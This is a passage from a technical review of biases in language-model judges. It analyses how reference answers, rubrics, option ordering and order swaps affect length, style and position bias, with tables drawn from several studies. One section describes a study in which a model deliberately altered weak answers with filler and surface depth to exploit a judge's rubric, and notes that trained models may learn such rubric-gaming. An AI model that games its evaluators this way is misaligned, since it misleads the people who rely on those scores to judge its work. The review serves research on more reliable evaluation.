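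They compared three kinds of prompt with and without a reference. Two came from earlier work on LLMBar and on HREF, another benchmark of instruction following, and include little guidance on how to use the reference. The last row shows their own prompts, of which RefEval is the one with a reference. All figures are percentages averaged over the 11 judges.

| Prompt | LLMBar, adversarial pairs | LLMBar, ordinary pairs | MT-Bench | Average of five datasets |
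|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 61.7 → 66.3 | 83.1 → 85.5 | 74.6 → 74.5 | 72.3 → 74.0 |
| HREF | 54.0 → 62.3 | 84.1 → 85.3 | 76.5 → 76.5 | 72.5 → 74.8 |
| Shi and colleagues | 67.8 → 74.9 | 83.4 → 86.8 | 70.9 → 76.7 | 73.7 → 79.1 |

A reference added about two points on average with little guidance, and 5.4 with the RefEval instructions. Shi and colleagues report a gain of 6.8 points, but they compare RefEval with the older LLMBar prompt, which differs in more than the reference. The 5.4-point gain is over their own prompt without a reference, which is a closer comparison because it shares most of RefEval's wording, including a rule that answers should be brief unless the user asks for an explanation. But the 5.4 points also include the effect of RefEval's added rule against content beyond the reference.

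Weaker judges generally gained the most. Mistral Nemo improved from 63.7% to 73.2% and Llama 3.1 8B from 71.8% to 79.4%, while Llama 3.1 70B gained only 0.3 points. Qwen 2.5 14B fell slightly, from 83.3% to 82.4%, despite the claim in an appendix that every judge improved significantly. GPT-4o scored 87.6% with RefEval when it used references it had written itself, compared with 86.8% without a reference.

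Shi and colleagues also report that better references help strong judges. A researcher revised 23 of GPT-4o's references for the adversarial pairs, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.4%. This is weak evidence because all 23 came from pairs that GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so new references could hardly make its score worse. Another table in the paper gives GPT-4o's accuracy with the unrevised references as 88.9%, which would leave no gain.

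### Training a model on reference-guided verdicts

Better verdicts matter most when they are used as training data. Shi and colleagues first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to imitate DeepSeek-V3's answers to the 60,000 instructions. The model then wrote five new answers to each instruction and judged all ten pairs. Finally, the researchers trained it to prefer its highest-rated answer to its lowest-rated one.

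| Judge during training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 53.9 | 42.2 |
| The model itself, without a reference | 67.5 | 53.8 |
| The model itself, with a reference | 73.1 | 58.7 |
| ArmoRM, a trained reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both use a strong model to compare the trained model's answers with GPT-4's. The references added 5.6 points on AlpacaEval and 4.9 on Arena-Hard, which brought the model level with one trained on ArmoRM's scores. The same method raised a Qwen2.5-7B model's score from 65.1 to 70.0 on AlpacaEval and from 71.8 to 74.1 on Arena-Hard.

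These scores come from other judges, so they could partly reflect those judges' preferences. The AlpacaEval figures are statistically corrected for answer length, so padding is unlikely to explain the gain there. But Shi and colleagues do not report how long the trained models' answers were, which leaves it unclear whether reference-guided verdicts made the models write more or less than verdicts without a reference. That comparison would have been a useful indirect test of length bias.

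### Accuracy and bias with a reference

Krumdick and colleagues measured only agreement on correctness, and Shi and colleagues measured only agreement with human preferences. Neither study used expansion pairs or pairs that differ only in formatting to compare a judge's bias with and without a reference. Krumdick and colleagues also told the judges to ignore length in both conditions, so their experiment could not show whether a reference reduces length bias more than that instruction does.

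Soumik implemented a reference-guided prompt alongside the other remedies and could have used the controlled pairs to test whether it reduces bias. But the paper gives no figures for this prompt, and the appendix that should contain them has only a heading. Soumik also describes a public release that includes the individual verdicts, from which other researchers could calculate the signed bias scores.

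LLMBar's adversarial pairs, in which the worse answer is superficially attractive, are the closest to a test of style bias. References raised accuracy on these pairs by 4.6 to 8.3 points with all three kinds of prompt. With the LLMBar and HREF prompts, references barely changed agreement on MT-Bench. References therefore seem to help most when an answer's appearance misleads the judge.

But the reference also shows the judge what following the instruction looks like, so the judge could reject the worse answer for not following it and still favor good formatting just as much. Testing the judge on pairs of answers with equal content but different formatting would distinguish between these explanations.

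RefEval raised the average accuracy of the two largest open judges, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, from 75.6% to 81.3% on the adversarial pairs, but their agreement with people on MT-Bench fell from 81.1% to 79.5%. The fall could be due to chance, since the test used only 200 MT-Bench pairs. If it is real, it resembles the trade-off that Zhou and colleagues saw when they subtracted a score for surface quality.

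### When the reference is wrong

To measure the effect of a bad reference, Krumdick and colleagues edited the human-written references to give wrong answers in the same style. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, kappa was 0.21 with these edited references, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.69 with the original human references. A reference taken from an unrelated question did not lower kappa, which was 0.50. The judges relied on the reference's content and marked correct answers as incorrect because those answers disagreed with it.

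The judges had instructions to treat the reference as always correct, but GPT-4o sometimes overruled it. In one case, the altered reference swapped the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account. GPT-4o noted the inaccuracies and marked the correct answer as correct. None of the other judges did this.

References that GPT-4o wrote and people checked scored 0.61, not significantly different from the 0.69 for human references. A developer can therefore have a model write the references and pay people only to check them. Checking matters most when the judge writes its own references, because if it makes the same mistake in the reference and in its own candidate answer, the wrong answer will match the reference. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges wrongly accepted their own answers more often than those of other models, and the gap was especially large when they used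 their own references or none.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging Against the Reference* that scores became unreliable when the reference conflicted with what the judge had learned in training. This could happen even with a correct reference, for example if it gives the current rate of a tax that changed after the judge's training ended. *Curse of Knowledge* also studies references that mislead judges.

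Weaker references that are not deliberately wrong do less harm. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, Shi and colleagues measured accuracy on four datasets of 85.6% with references from GPT-4o, 83.4% with references from Tulu-2-7B, a much smaller model, and 83.2% with no references. The weak references therefore made almost no difference to this judge. The paper makes their benefit look larger by comparing the Tulu figure with a baseline of 80.3%, which is the judge's score on the adversarial pairs alone.

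### Good answers that differ from the reference

A reference answer shows one way to answer. A program can sort a list in several ways, and a proof by contradiction can be as sound as a direct one. A judge that looks for resemblance to the reference may mark down a correct answer that takes a different approach.

Similarity to a reference answer is a poor guide to which answer is better, even on questions with a single correct answer. Krumdick and colleagues had simple programs pick the answer more similar to the human reference. Counting shared words and phrases (ROUGE) gave a kappa of 0.26, and the best method, which compared numerical representations of the texts' meaning, reached 0.38. The judges scored between 0.50 and 0.87 with the same references, so they were evidently doing more than matching text. However, the study didn't separate correct answers that followed the reference's method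 from those that used another.

The RefMatch results also suggest that a judge should not rely on similarity alone. RefMatch averaged 77.7% across the 11 open judges, 1.4 points below RefEval. With GPT-4o as the judge, it scored 84.6%, lower than the 86.8% Shi and colleagues obtained without a reference.

The difficulty should be greater for open-ended requests, such as the travel blog post in MT-Bench, which have many good answers. Neither study tested them thoroughly. Krumdick and colleagues used only questions with definite answers, and Shi and colleagues left brainstorming and open questions out of their HREF sample, partly because such tasks are more subjective. In their training experiment, references helped both models substantially with coding and mathematics. On creative tasks, references helped Qwen less but still helped Llama considerably.

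Developers can use more than one reference. Shi and colleagues ran separate comparisons with references from different models and took a majority vote, which raised average accuracy from 81.4% with one reference to 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five. Using five references takes five times as many judging calls and adds less than one percentage point, although the gain might be larger on creative tasks alone. RevisEval, an earlier method they describe, adapts the reference to the answer being judged. This should help the judge recognize a valid answer that differs from the original reference, but the adapted reference could also copy that answer's length and style.

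### When the reference sets the length and format

A reference answer can create a length bias in a judge that had none, because the judge may treat the reference's length and format as part of the standard. Suppose a question needs four facts, and a model writes a long reference with those four and six optional ones. A short answer with only the four needed facts matches 40% of the reference, while a long answer with nine of the ten matches 90%. A judge that counts matches would choose the long answer even if the user gained nothing from the extra facts.

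The risk is greater when the reference comes from a model that tends to write long answers with headings and bullets. RefMatch adds to it by telling the judge to match style. RefEval partly limits it by discouraging content beyond the reference, but a judge using it could still mark down an answer for being shorter or plainer than the reference.

Neither study varied the length or format of the references while keeping their content the same, so the size of this effect is unknown. A developer could measure it by writing each reference as a short paragraph, a padded paragraph and a bulleted list, then running the judge on the same expansion and style pairs with each version and with no reference. If the signed bias scores shift toward the form of the reference, the judge is favoring answers that match the reference's style.

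Until someone runs that test, a short, plain reference that contains only what the user needs seems the safer choice. On questions that take several steps to solve, however, a judge that sees only the final result has less to help it find the mistake in a long solution. Krumdick and colleagues included every necessary step in their references.

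## Detailed rubrics

A rubric lists what any good response should do, whereas a reference answer gives the judge one example of a good response. Two very different answers can therefore both score well under a rubric. Developers write rubrics so that the judge scores the qualities they care about, such as accuracy, rather than relying on a general impression that length or formatting might influence. But longer answers can meet some common criteria more easily.

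### How rubrics differ

With the simplest rubrics, the judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 on criteria that apply to almost any question, such as accuracy and clarity. More detailed versions also describe what an answer must do to earn each score. Other rubrics are lists of yes/no checks written for one specific question. If a user asks whether water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and why, the checks might be "Does the answer say yes?" and "Does it give lower air pressure as the reason?"

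A rubric can also mix these forms. *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source framework for rubric-based judging, comes with CHARM-100, a set of chatbot conversations that combines yes/no checks, graded scales and unordered categories.

The developer then decides whether the judge scores all the criteria in one call or each in a separate call. Separate calls cost more because a rubric with five criteria needs five calls for each answer.

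Finally, the scores have to become a verdict. A program can compute a total for each answer and choose the higher one:

T(a) = Σ_k w_k · s_k(a)

Here s_k(a) is the score of answer a on criterion k, and w_k is the weight of that criterion. Alternatively, the judge can state its verdict freely after filling in the scores. It can then score answer A higher on every criterion and still choose B, so a bias can affect the verdict even when the scores are fair. With a computed total, a bias can only enter through the scores, where the developer can look for it.

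Rubrics also differ in how finely they can separate answers. Five equally weighted criteria with scores from 1 to 5 allow 21 different totals, from 5 to 25. Two yes/no checks allow only three totals, so many answers will tie.

### A five-criterion rubric on five judges

Soumik tested a rubric with general criteria. The judge scored accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and reasoning depth from 1 to 5, then freely stated its verdict in a separate field. The judge could consult its scores, but no program added them up.

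The table compares this rubric with the plain baseline prompt on the 400 MT-Bench pairs. The rubric's agreement figures were calculated from Soumik's kappa values and verdict counts.

| Judge | Agreement with humans | Kappa | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% → 66.0% | 0.455 → 0.457 | 12 → 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% → 60.0% | 0.358 → 0.388 | 98 → 97 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% → 64.0% | 0.440 → 0.427 | 14 → 22 |
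| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% → 67.2% | 0.440 → 0.480 | 14 → 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% → 65.5% | 0.416 → 0.451 | 17 → 24 |

All five changes, from −1.0 to +2.2 points, are too small for the sample to detect reliably. Filling in the rubric's five scores left Claude's many ties almost unchanged, whereas writing out a step-by-step analysis had removed most of them and raised Claude's agreement.

On LLMBar, where the worse answer often looks better, the rubric lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 58.5%. The drop of 16 pairs out of 200 is about 1.7 standard errors if we treat the two runs as independent, so it could be due to chance. If the drop is real, it may be because superficially attractive answers tend to look complete and well reasoned, and the rubric had Llama score those qualities. Llama may also have declared more ties, as it did on MT-Bench, and every tie on LLMBar counts as an error.

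Soumik's paper does not give length or style scores for the rubric alone. It reports that reasoning reduced style bias more than the other strategies, so the rubric was less effective than reasoning against markdown bias. For length, the closest figures come from a prompt that combined the rubric with reasoning and an order swap. Four of the five judges favored longer answers more with this combination than with reasoning alone, by 0.02 to 0.10, and Gemini 2.5 Pro favored them less, by 0.08. These differences are small, and the order swap could have caused some of them.

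Tapwal and colleagues provide better evidence that criteria can increase length bias. In their tests with padded summaries, small open judges gave padding more credit when the prompt named four criteria, including completeness.

### How completeness and depth can reward padding

Suppose a judge scores a short answer and a padded version with the same useful content. The padded answer's lead is

Δ = Σ_k w_k · [s_k(padded) − s_k(short)]

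A judge without length bias would give both versions the same score on most criteria, and perhaps score the padded one lower for clarity. But completeness and depth have no obvious upper limit, so a judge without a description of what a complete answer contains may treat each additional sentence as a sign that the answer is more complete.

This invented example uses Soumik's five criteria. The user asks whether water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and why. The short answer says yes, because air pressure falls with altitude and water boils when its vapor pressure matches the pressure around it. The padded answer gives the same explanation, then repeats it, describes the history of the thermometer and lists some famous mountains.

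| Criterion | Short answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 | 5 |
| Relevance | 5 | 4 |
| Completeness | 3 | 5 |
| Clarity | 5 | 4 |
| Reasoning depth | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | **21** | **23** |
| Deduction for repeated or unrequested material | 0 | −3 |
| **Total after the deduction** | **21** | **20** |

The padded answer loses a total of two points on relevance and clarity but gains four on completeness and reasoning depth. Completeness and reasoning depth overlap, so the judge rewards the same extra text twice. Merging them into one criterion, with a score of 5 for the padded answer and 3 for the other, would give both answers 18 points.

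Giving accuracy more weight would not help here, because both answers have the same accuracy score. When two answers have equally good content, the verdict depends only on the criteria that length or style can affect. For example, if a judge gives a markdown answer one extra point for clarity and scores everything else equally, the markdown answer wins, however small the weight on clarity. A developer could require a minimum lead before declaring a winner, but that would also turn some real differences into ties.

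The example deducts one point for each of the three unnecessary passages, which is enough to reverse the verdict. But the deduction only offsets the inflated scores and doesn't correct them. With two unnecessary passages, the answers would tie at 21, and with one, the padded answer would still win by a point. The deduction could also penalize a useful addition, such as a warning that food takes longer to cook at altitude. It would be especially risky with a judge that already marks padding down.

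Another option is to define the top score so that extra text cannot raise it. The completeness criterion could read "5 = answers every part of the question. Further material does not raise the score." The reasoning criterion might give 5 points to any answer that correctly explains what the user asked about. Both answers would then get full marks on these two criteria, and the short one would win by 25 to 23 because it is clearer and more relevant. Even that lead would be too large if readers didn't mind the padding.

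Both answers would pass the two yes/no checks from earlier, so they would tie. The padding would not affect the scores, but neither would a false claim about the history of the thermometer. The developer could add a check for false statements, although a judge may find this harder than checking whether an answer contains a particular fact.

None of these rewordings has a published test on expansion pairs. A developer could run one by scoring both versions of each answer and averaging the difference for each criterion. If padding raises the completeness score by 0.8 points and leaves the accuracy score unchanged, the completeness description is the one to rewrite. The same test on markdown and plain-text versions would show whether formatting changes only the clarity score or also the accuracy score, which should not depend on formatting.

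### Answers altered to exploit the rubric

A model trained on a judge's verdicts may learn to write whatever the rubric rewards. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how judges respond to answers altered to score well on a rubric. They had a language model write rubrics for 1,056 pairs of answers, covering 12 kinds of task, in which the better answer was known. GPT-4o-mini then altered the worse answer in each pair to raise its rubric score without fixing its faults.

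The rubric for open questions gave 45% of the weight to factual accuracy, 20% to completeness and depth, 20% to clarity and organization, 10% to language and style, and 5% to originality. For the completeness criterion, the instructions for altering an answer suggested adding generic filler, such as "Multiple factors exist", and repeating the question's premises as if they were insights. They also suggested adding one or two trivial facts, more academic words, and a remark that the matter "remains debated" to make the answer appear deep. Much of this is padding, so the experiment is directly relevant to length bias, although it does not separate the effect of padding from that of the other changes.

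The judges scored each answer separately, and the researchers counted two scores within half a point of each other as a tie. The table gives each judge's accuracy in percent, first without the rubric and then with it.

| Judge | Ordinary answers | Worse answer altered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.1 → 66.9 | 65.0 → 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.2 → 69.8 | 67.2 → 66.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.5 → 70.8 | 63.6 → 63.5 |
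| QwQ-32B | 68.6 → 70.3 | 68.7 → 66.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3 → 72.7 | 71.5 → 69.3 |
| o4-mini | 73.6 → 74.2 | 71.3 → 71.1 |

The rubric raised accuracy on ordinary answers for five of the six judges, by an average of 1.0 point across all six. When the worse answer had been altered, the rubric lowered accuracy for every judge, by an average of 1.0 point. Most of the changes for individual judges are small enough to be due to chance, since an accuracy of about 70% on 1,056 pairs has a standard error of 1.4 points.

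Altering the worse answers reduced accuracy by an average of 1.9 points without a rubric and 3.9 points with one. GPT-4o-mini gained most from the rubric on unaltered answers, but it also lost most when the answers were altered: its accuracy fell from 70.8% to 63.5%.

Similarly, reference answers raised accuracy on ordinary answers by 0.6 to 4.7 points but lowered it by 0.2 to 4.5 points when the worse answer imitated the reference's wording and structure.

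These figures probably overstate the problem for a typical mix of questions, because the researchers deliberately took more pairs from the kinds of task where their alterations had the largest effect. The alterations also came from a model instructed to exploit the rubric. An ordinary chatbot that has never seen the rubric would exploit its weaknesses less, but one trained repeatedly against the same rubric could exploit them more.

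The rubric asked for complete answers "without unnecessary digression" and for a balance between conciseness and thoroughness. Judges still did slightly worse on the altered answers with such rubrics than without them, so a phrase against digression may not be enough to keep padding from misleading judges.

### Gaps and overlaps between criteria

Li, Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways a rubric can mislead a judge. In what they call criteria loophole bias, the rubric omits a quality, and the judge misses a fault it might have caught without a rubric. The false claim about thermometers is an example, if the rubric only checks for the two facts the user needs. In criteria entanglement bias, the judge gives similar scores on criteria that should be separate. Psychologists call this a halo effect. A judge that gives an answer a high score for thoroughness might also raise its scores for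 clarity and accuracy, so length could affect criteria that do not mention it.

The researchers tested both biases on creative writing and role-played dialogue. A model altered each piece to exploit one of them, and the researchers counted how often the judge's score rose by at least half a point for creative writing or ten points for role-play. Scores for unaltered pieces sometimes rose that much too, so the table includes that rate as a baseline.

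| Judge | Writing: unaltered | Writing: loophole | Writing: entanglement | Role-play: unaltered | Role-play: loophole | Role-play: entanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 15% | 19% | 15% | 16% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15% | 27% | 29% | 15% | 14% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 15% | 22% | 4% | 2% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | 19% | 29% | 38% | 15% | 30% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8% | 18% | 34% | 13% | 25% | 21% |

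For creative writing, exploiting a loophole raised the rate by 8 to 12 percentage points, and exploiting entanglement raised it by 14 to 26. Some of these increases may be fair, because the model that altered the pieces could have improved them slightly despite instructions not to.

In role-play, the judge deducted points for specific faults and assessed each dimension independently. Li, Wang and colleagues say this method made loopholes negligible and reduced entanglement. Their figures support the first claim for GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, but not for QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, the two models with built-in reasoning, for which loopholes roughly doubled the rate. The two tasks also differ in more than the scoring method, so deductions may not explain the lower rates for the other three judges.

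Two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, also lost the most from the rubric on altered answers in the earlier test, at 2.2 points each. But o4-mini, another reasoning model, lost only 0.1. A developer therefore can't assume that a rubric is safer or riskier with a reasoning model than with an ordinary one.

### All criteria at once or one at a time

Scoring each criterion in a separate call should reduce the halo effect, because the judge doesn't see the scores it has already given. It also helps when there are many criteria to check. Li, Wang and colleagues gave judges role-played dialogues with up to 20 distinct faults, each tied to a detailed criterion. When the judges assessed all dimensions in one call, they found no more than about 15 faults, however many there were. Assessing one dimension at a time removed this limit, but judges then reported one or two faults even in dialogues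 that had none.

Both errors could affect length bias when the judge deducts points for faults. A long answer can contain more faults than a short one, so a judge that stops counting at 15 would deduct too few points from the longest and worst answers. If the judge also invents faults, and invents about the same number for every answer, they cancel out in a comparison, but if it invents more for longer answers, they penalize length. The study did not test these predictions, because it measured faults in dialogues of a similar kind and did not vary length.

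Judges often mark partly met requirements as fully met, so a list of separate checks also needs precise wording, such as "lists all three plans" instead of "covers the plans".

A developer can make fewer calls by separating only the criteria most likely to influence one another. In the boiling-water example, the judge could score accuracy in one call and clarity in another, so that a neat layout is less likely to raise the accuracy score. The layout can still affect both scores directly, though, because the judge sees it in both calls.

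### The order of the score options

A rubric that describes each score resembles a multiple-choice question, and judges can prefer an option because of its position in the list. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested this on six open models from the GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 families. They presented the five score descriptions in ten different orders, with each score appearing twice in each position. A judge that responds only to the descriptions should then choose each position 20% of the time.

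Most of the judges did not choose evenly across option positions. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even, at 20.3% and 21.1%. The direction of the bias depends on the model, so no single order suits every judge.

Changing the number of options did not remove the preference. For five of the six judges, it was weakest with three or five options and strongest with two or nine. On a scale from 0 to 1, its strength in Gemma-3-27B was 0.17 with two options, 0.07 with three, 0.11 with five and 0.22 with nine. A developer who replaces a 5-point scale with a two-option one may therefore reduce another source of error but strengthen this preference.

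Xu and colleagues also tried changing the prompt, and measured how much each position shifts the judge's choice. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options barely changed the average, which was 0.373 compared with 0.377. Yin and colleagues found something very similar when they warned judges about length. Step-by-step checking reduced the average to 0.347, while writing the options as a paragraph raised it to 0.455. Adding worked examples for the top and bottom scores reduced it the most, to 0.249.

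Example answers for each score could introduce a length bias of their own. If the example for a score of 5 is long and the one for a score of 1 is short, the judge may associate length with quality. Developers can avoid this by giving the examples similar lengths and the same formatting.

When a judge scores several criteria in one call, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. Xu and colleagues tested this on stories with six criteria and summaries with four. In 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, the average score depended significantly on where the criterion appeared in the list. The largest shift was 0.80 points on a 5-point scale, for Qwen3.5-9B on the summaries. In the boiling-water example, shifts of that size on completeness and clarity could change which answer wins.

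### Score labels and scored references

Even the labels on a scale can affect the scores. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) began *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* after noticing similar instability in a judge for a financial advice assistant. When they added one example of a 4-point answer to the prompt, the scores of unrelated answers shifted.

Their baseline prompt listed the descriptions from score 1 to score 5, with ordinary numerals and no reference answer. They reversed or shuffled the descriptions, replaced the numerals with letters or Roman numerals, or added a reference answer with a score of 5. The table gives the percentage of scores that changed in their largest dataset (2,780 answers).

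| Judge | Reversed order | Random order | Letter grades | Roman numerals | Reference scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 22.6 | 18.2 | 16.5 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2 | 30.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 28.9 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2 | 34.9 | 30.5 | 33.0 | 36.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0 | 28.0 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 35.4 |

When the order or labels changed a score, it moved by 1.1 to 1.2 points on average, so most of these changes were a single step on the scale. The judges ran at temperature 0, which reduces random variation but may not remove it, so some of these changes might have occurred even with the same prompt.

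The reference answer changed the most scores for every judge except Qwen3-8B, but that isn't necessarily a bias. A reference gives the judge new information, and a score that changes because the judge now notices an error has improved. Reversing a list or replacing "5" with "A" adds no information about the answer, so the score changes that result are easier to call errors.

Neither study of order and labels compared short answers with long ones. If the judge uses the same prompt for both answers, a general tendency toward higher or lower scores affects both and partly cancels out in a comparison. This tendency therefore makes the rubric less stable without necessarily favoring length. But a developer who adds a rubric and sees the length bias change should first check whether reordering the same criteria produces a similar change.

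### Averaging over different orders

A developer can reduce order effects by running the same rubric in several orders and averaging the scores. Xu and colleagues compared ten balanced orders, ten random orders, and one fixed order repeated ten times. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. In eight of the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, scores from balanced orders correlated significantly better with human ratings than scores from the fixed order, by up to 0.083. The other four combinations showed no clear difference.

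For judges that improved, averaging scores over three orders gave about two-thirds of the gain from averaging over ten, and five gave about 85%. Repeating one fixed order ten times gave only 8% of that gain, because a judge at temperature 0 mostly repeats the same score.

With four candidate answers per prompt, switching from the fixed order to the balanced average also changed the top answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no overall preference for a position, changed its top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts.

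Some of those changes may be broken ties. A fixed order at temperature 0 gives mostly whole-number scores, so two answers can easily tie for first place. Averaging over ten orders can separate them, with scores of 4.3 and 4.1 for example, without reversing a ranking. This helps a program that has to choose between them, but it doesn't guarantee that the higher-scoring answer is better. If the judge gives extra credit for length under every order of the rubric, the average will include that credit too, and may turn a tie between a short answer and its padded version into a win for the padded version.

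## Judging each pair in both orders

A judge may also favor whichever answer appears first or second in the prompt, which researchers call position bias. In an order swap, the judge compares the same pair twice, with the answers in opposite positions, and a program combines the two verdicts. Changing the order of a rubric's criteria, by contrast, leaves the answers in the same places. Soumik describes swapping the order of the answers as the most common remedy for judge bias, but researchers designed it to correct for position, not length or style.

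### Two ways to combine the verdicts

Suppose the short answer is labeled A in the first call and B in the second. The program has to swap the labels back in the second verdict, because an "A" there is a vote for the long answer.

Under the cautious rule that Zheng and colleagues use, an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and any disagreement counts as a tie. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes having the judge score both answers in each order, then averaging each answer's scores. If the short answer gets 8 and the long one 7 in the first order, and they get 7 and 9 in the second, the averages are 7.5 and 8. The long answer wins, whereas the cautious rule would produce a tie.

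Zheng and colleagues also suggest judging each pair once, in a random order. This needs half as many judgments as using both orders, and position effects cancel out over many pairs. It suits a ranking of two models over hundreds of questions, but any single verdict may still depend on the order.

### Why length bias remains

A logistic model shows what the swap can correct:

P(longer answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q + λ ± β))

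Here q is how much better the longer answer's content is, λ is the credit the judge gives for length, and β is the credit it gives for being first. The sign before β is plus when the longer answer comes first and minus when it comes second. The formula is a version of the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. *DIAL* (2026) cites work from 1977 that added an order effect to such models.

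Swapping the answers changes the sign of only the position term. Length moves with the answer, so λ favors the longer one in both orders. With equal quality (q = 0), a length effect of 0.8 and a position effect of 0.5, the longer answer wins 78.6% of the time when it comes first and 57.4% when it comes second. The average is 68.0%, where an unbiased judge would give 50%. Without a position effect, the longer answer would win 69.0% of the time, so averaging removes nearly all of the position effect but leaves the length bias almost unchanged.

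The tie rule doesn't help either. If chance affects the two calls independently, the judge in this example picks the longer answer in both orders 45.1% of the time and the shorter one in both 9.1% of the time, and the rest are ties. The signed bias score is 0.36, the same as with averaging (0.680 − 0.320). Among the pairs that still have a winner, the longer answer wins 83% of the time, so a developer who discards the ties will see a stronger preference for length than in either order alone.

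A judge that always picked the longer answer would pick the same answer in both orders, so consistent verdicts are no evidence that a judge is free of length bias.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested order swapping on a ranking benchmark built to contain a misleading length preference. The judge's rankings scored 0.61 with or without the swap, while a statistical correction for length raised the score to 0.85. A similar correction for length and format also helped GPT-4o-mini on LLMBar, where the model had judged every pair in both orders. Accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.86 on one adversarial subset and from 0.63 to 0.80 on another, but hardly changed on the ordinary pairs. That correction requires labeled pairs to estimate how much of the judge's preference for length is misleading.

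### Position bias in the judges of 2023

Position effects were very large when researchers introduced the order swap. Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT compare answers from Vicuna-13B, a small open model, with ChatGPT's own answers to 80 questions. Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. GPT-4 favored the first answer instead, and with it as the judge, Vicuna won 51.3% when first and 23.8% when second. The prompt for both judges included an instruction not to let the order affect their judgment, so a warning did not remove this bias either.

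GPT-4's verdict depended on the order much more often when the answers were closer in quality. It changed on 46.3% of the pairs from Vicuna and ChatGPT, but on only 5.0% when Vicuna was compared with a weaker model, Alpaca-13B. Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern with other models. They also built pairs of very similar answers by sampling GPT-3.5 twice. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65.0% of these pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%, and most of the inconsistent verdicts favored the first answer.

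Averaging over both orders improved agreement with people only slightly. When Wang and colleagues replaced six calls in one order with three in each order, GPT-4's agreement rose from 60.9% to 62.5% and ChatGPT's from 55.6% to 58.7%, a gain of between one and three of the 80 questions. *JudgeLM* (2023) criticized the tie rule as a compromise that doubles the cost without making the judge more reliable.

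### An order swap on five judges of 2025

Soumik applied the tie rule to the same five judges and the same pairs as in the other experiments. Each cell gives the baseline figure, then the figure with an order swap.

| Judge | Agreement with humans on MT-Bench | Ties on MT-Bench | Accuracy on LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% → 66.7% | 12 → 54 | 83.5% → 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% → 58.8% | 98 → 131 | 74.0% → 70.0% |
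| GPT-4o | 65.0% → 66.5% | 14 → 83 | 73.4% → 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% → 68.0% | 14 → 67 | 66.5% → 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% → 68.2% | 17 → 51 | 80.0% → 78.5% |

For every judge, agreement on MT-Bench rose, by 0.7 to 4.7 points, and accuracy on LLMBar fell, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. (Soumik's text gives the range as both 3 to 13 and 4 to 13 points, but the results table supports neither.) On MT-Bench, only the gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash is significant, and it is no longer significant after correction for 20 comparisons. The drops on LLMBar for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama are still significant after that correction.

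Both results follow from the tie rule. Apart from random variation between runs, the rule can only replace a winner with a tie, so on MT-Bench it can gain agreement only on the 97 pairs that people called ties. On LLMBar a tie is never correct, so each new tie either lowers accuracy or leaves it unchanged.

Soumik advises against the order swap on pairs with a clear winner, which makes sense if a tie counts as a failure. But GPT-4o lost correct verdicts on LLMBar because it did not repeat them when the answers were reversed. Its single-order accuracy of 73.4% therefore overstates how reliably it recognizes the better answer. Breaking the new ties at random would give an expected accuracy close to the judge's average over the two orders, so the swap would lose little accuracy, though it would require a second call.

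Judging each pair in both orders changed style bias by at most 0.06 and length bias by at most 0.16, with no consistent direction across the judges. The baseline style scores were already averaged over mirrored pairs, so there was little position effect left to remove. With 50 expansion pairs, a change of 0.16 amounts to only eight verdicts changing from a winner to a tie.

### Little average bias, many reversed verdicts

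Soumik also reports that position bias was at most 0.04 for all five judges and calls it negligible, in sharp contrast to the 2023 results. However, this figure comes from 50 pairs of identical answers. The judges that Zheng and colleagues tested would also have shown no position bias on this test, because they declared a tie every time on identical answers, but they were very inconsistent on similar ones.

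In the more recent *The Format is the Filter*, judges scored each pair from +2 (the first answer is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). Half the sum of the scores from the two orders measures the preference for a position, and half the difference measures the preference for an answer. A DeepSeek judge called a tie on 95.8% of pairs of identical answers, but when the answers differed, it favored the second position by 0.33. Identical text is easy to recognize, so a judge can call a tie without comparing the answers' quality.

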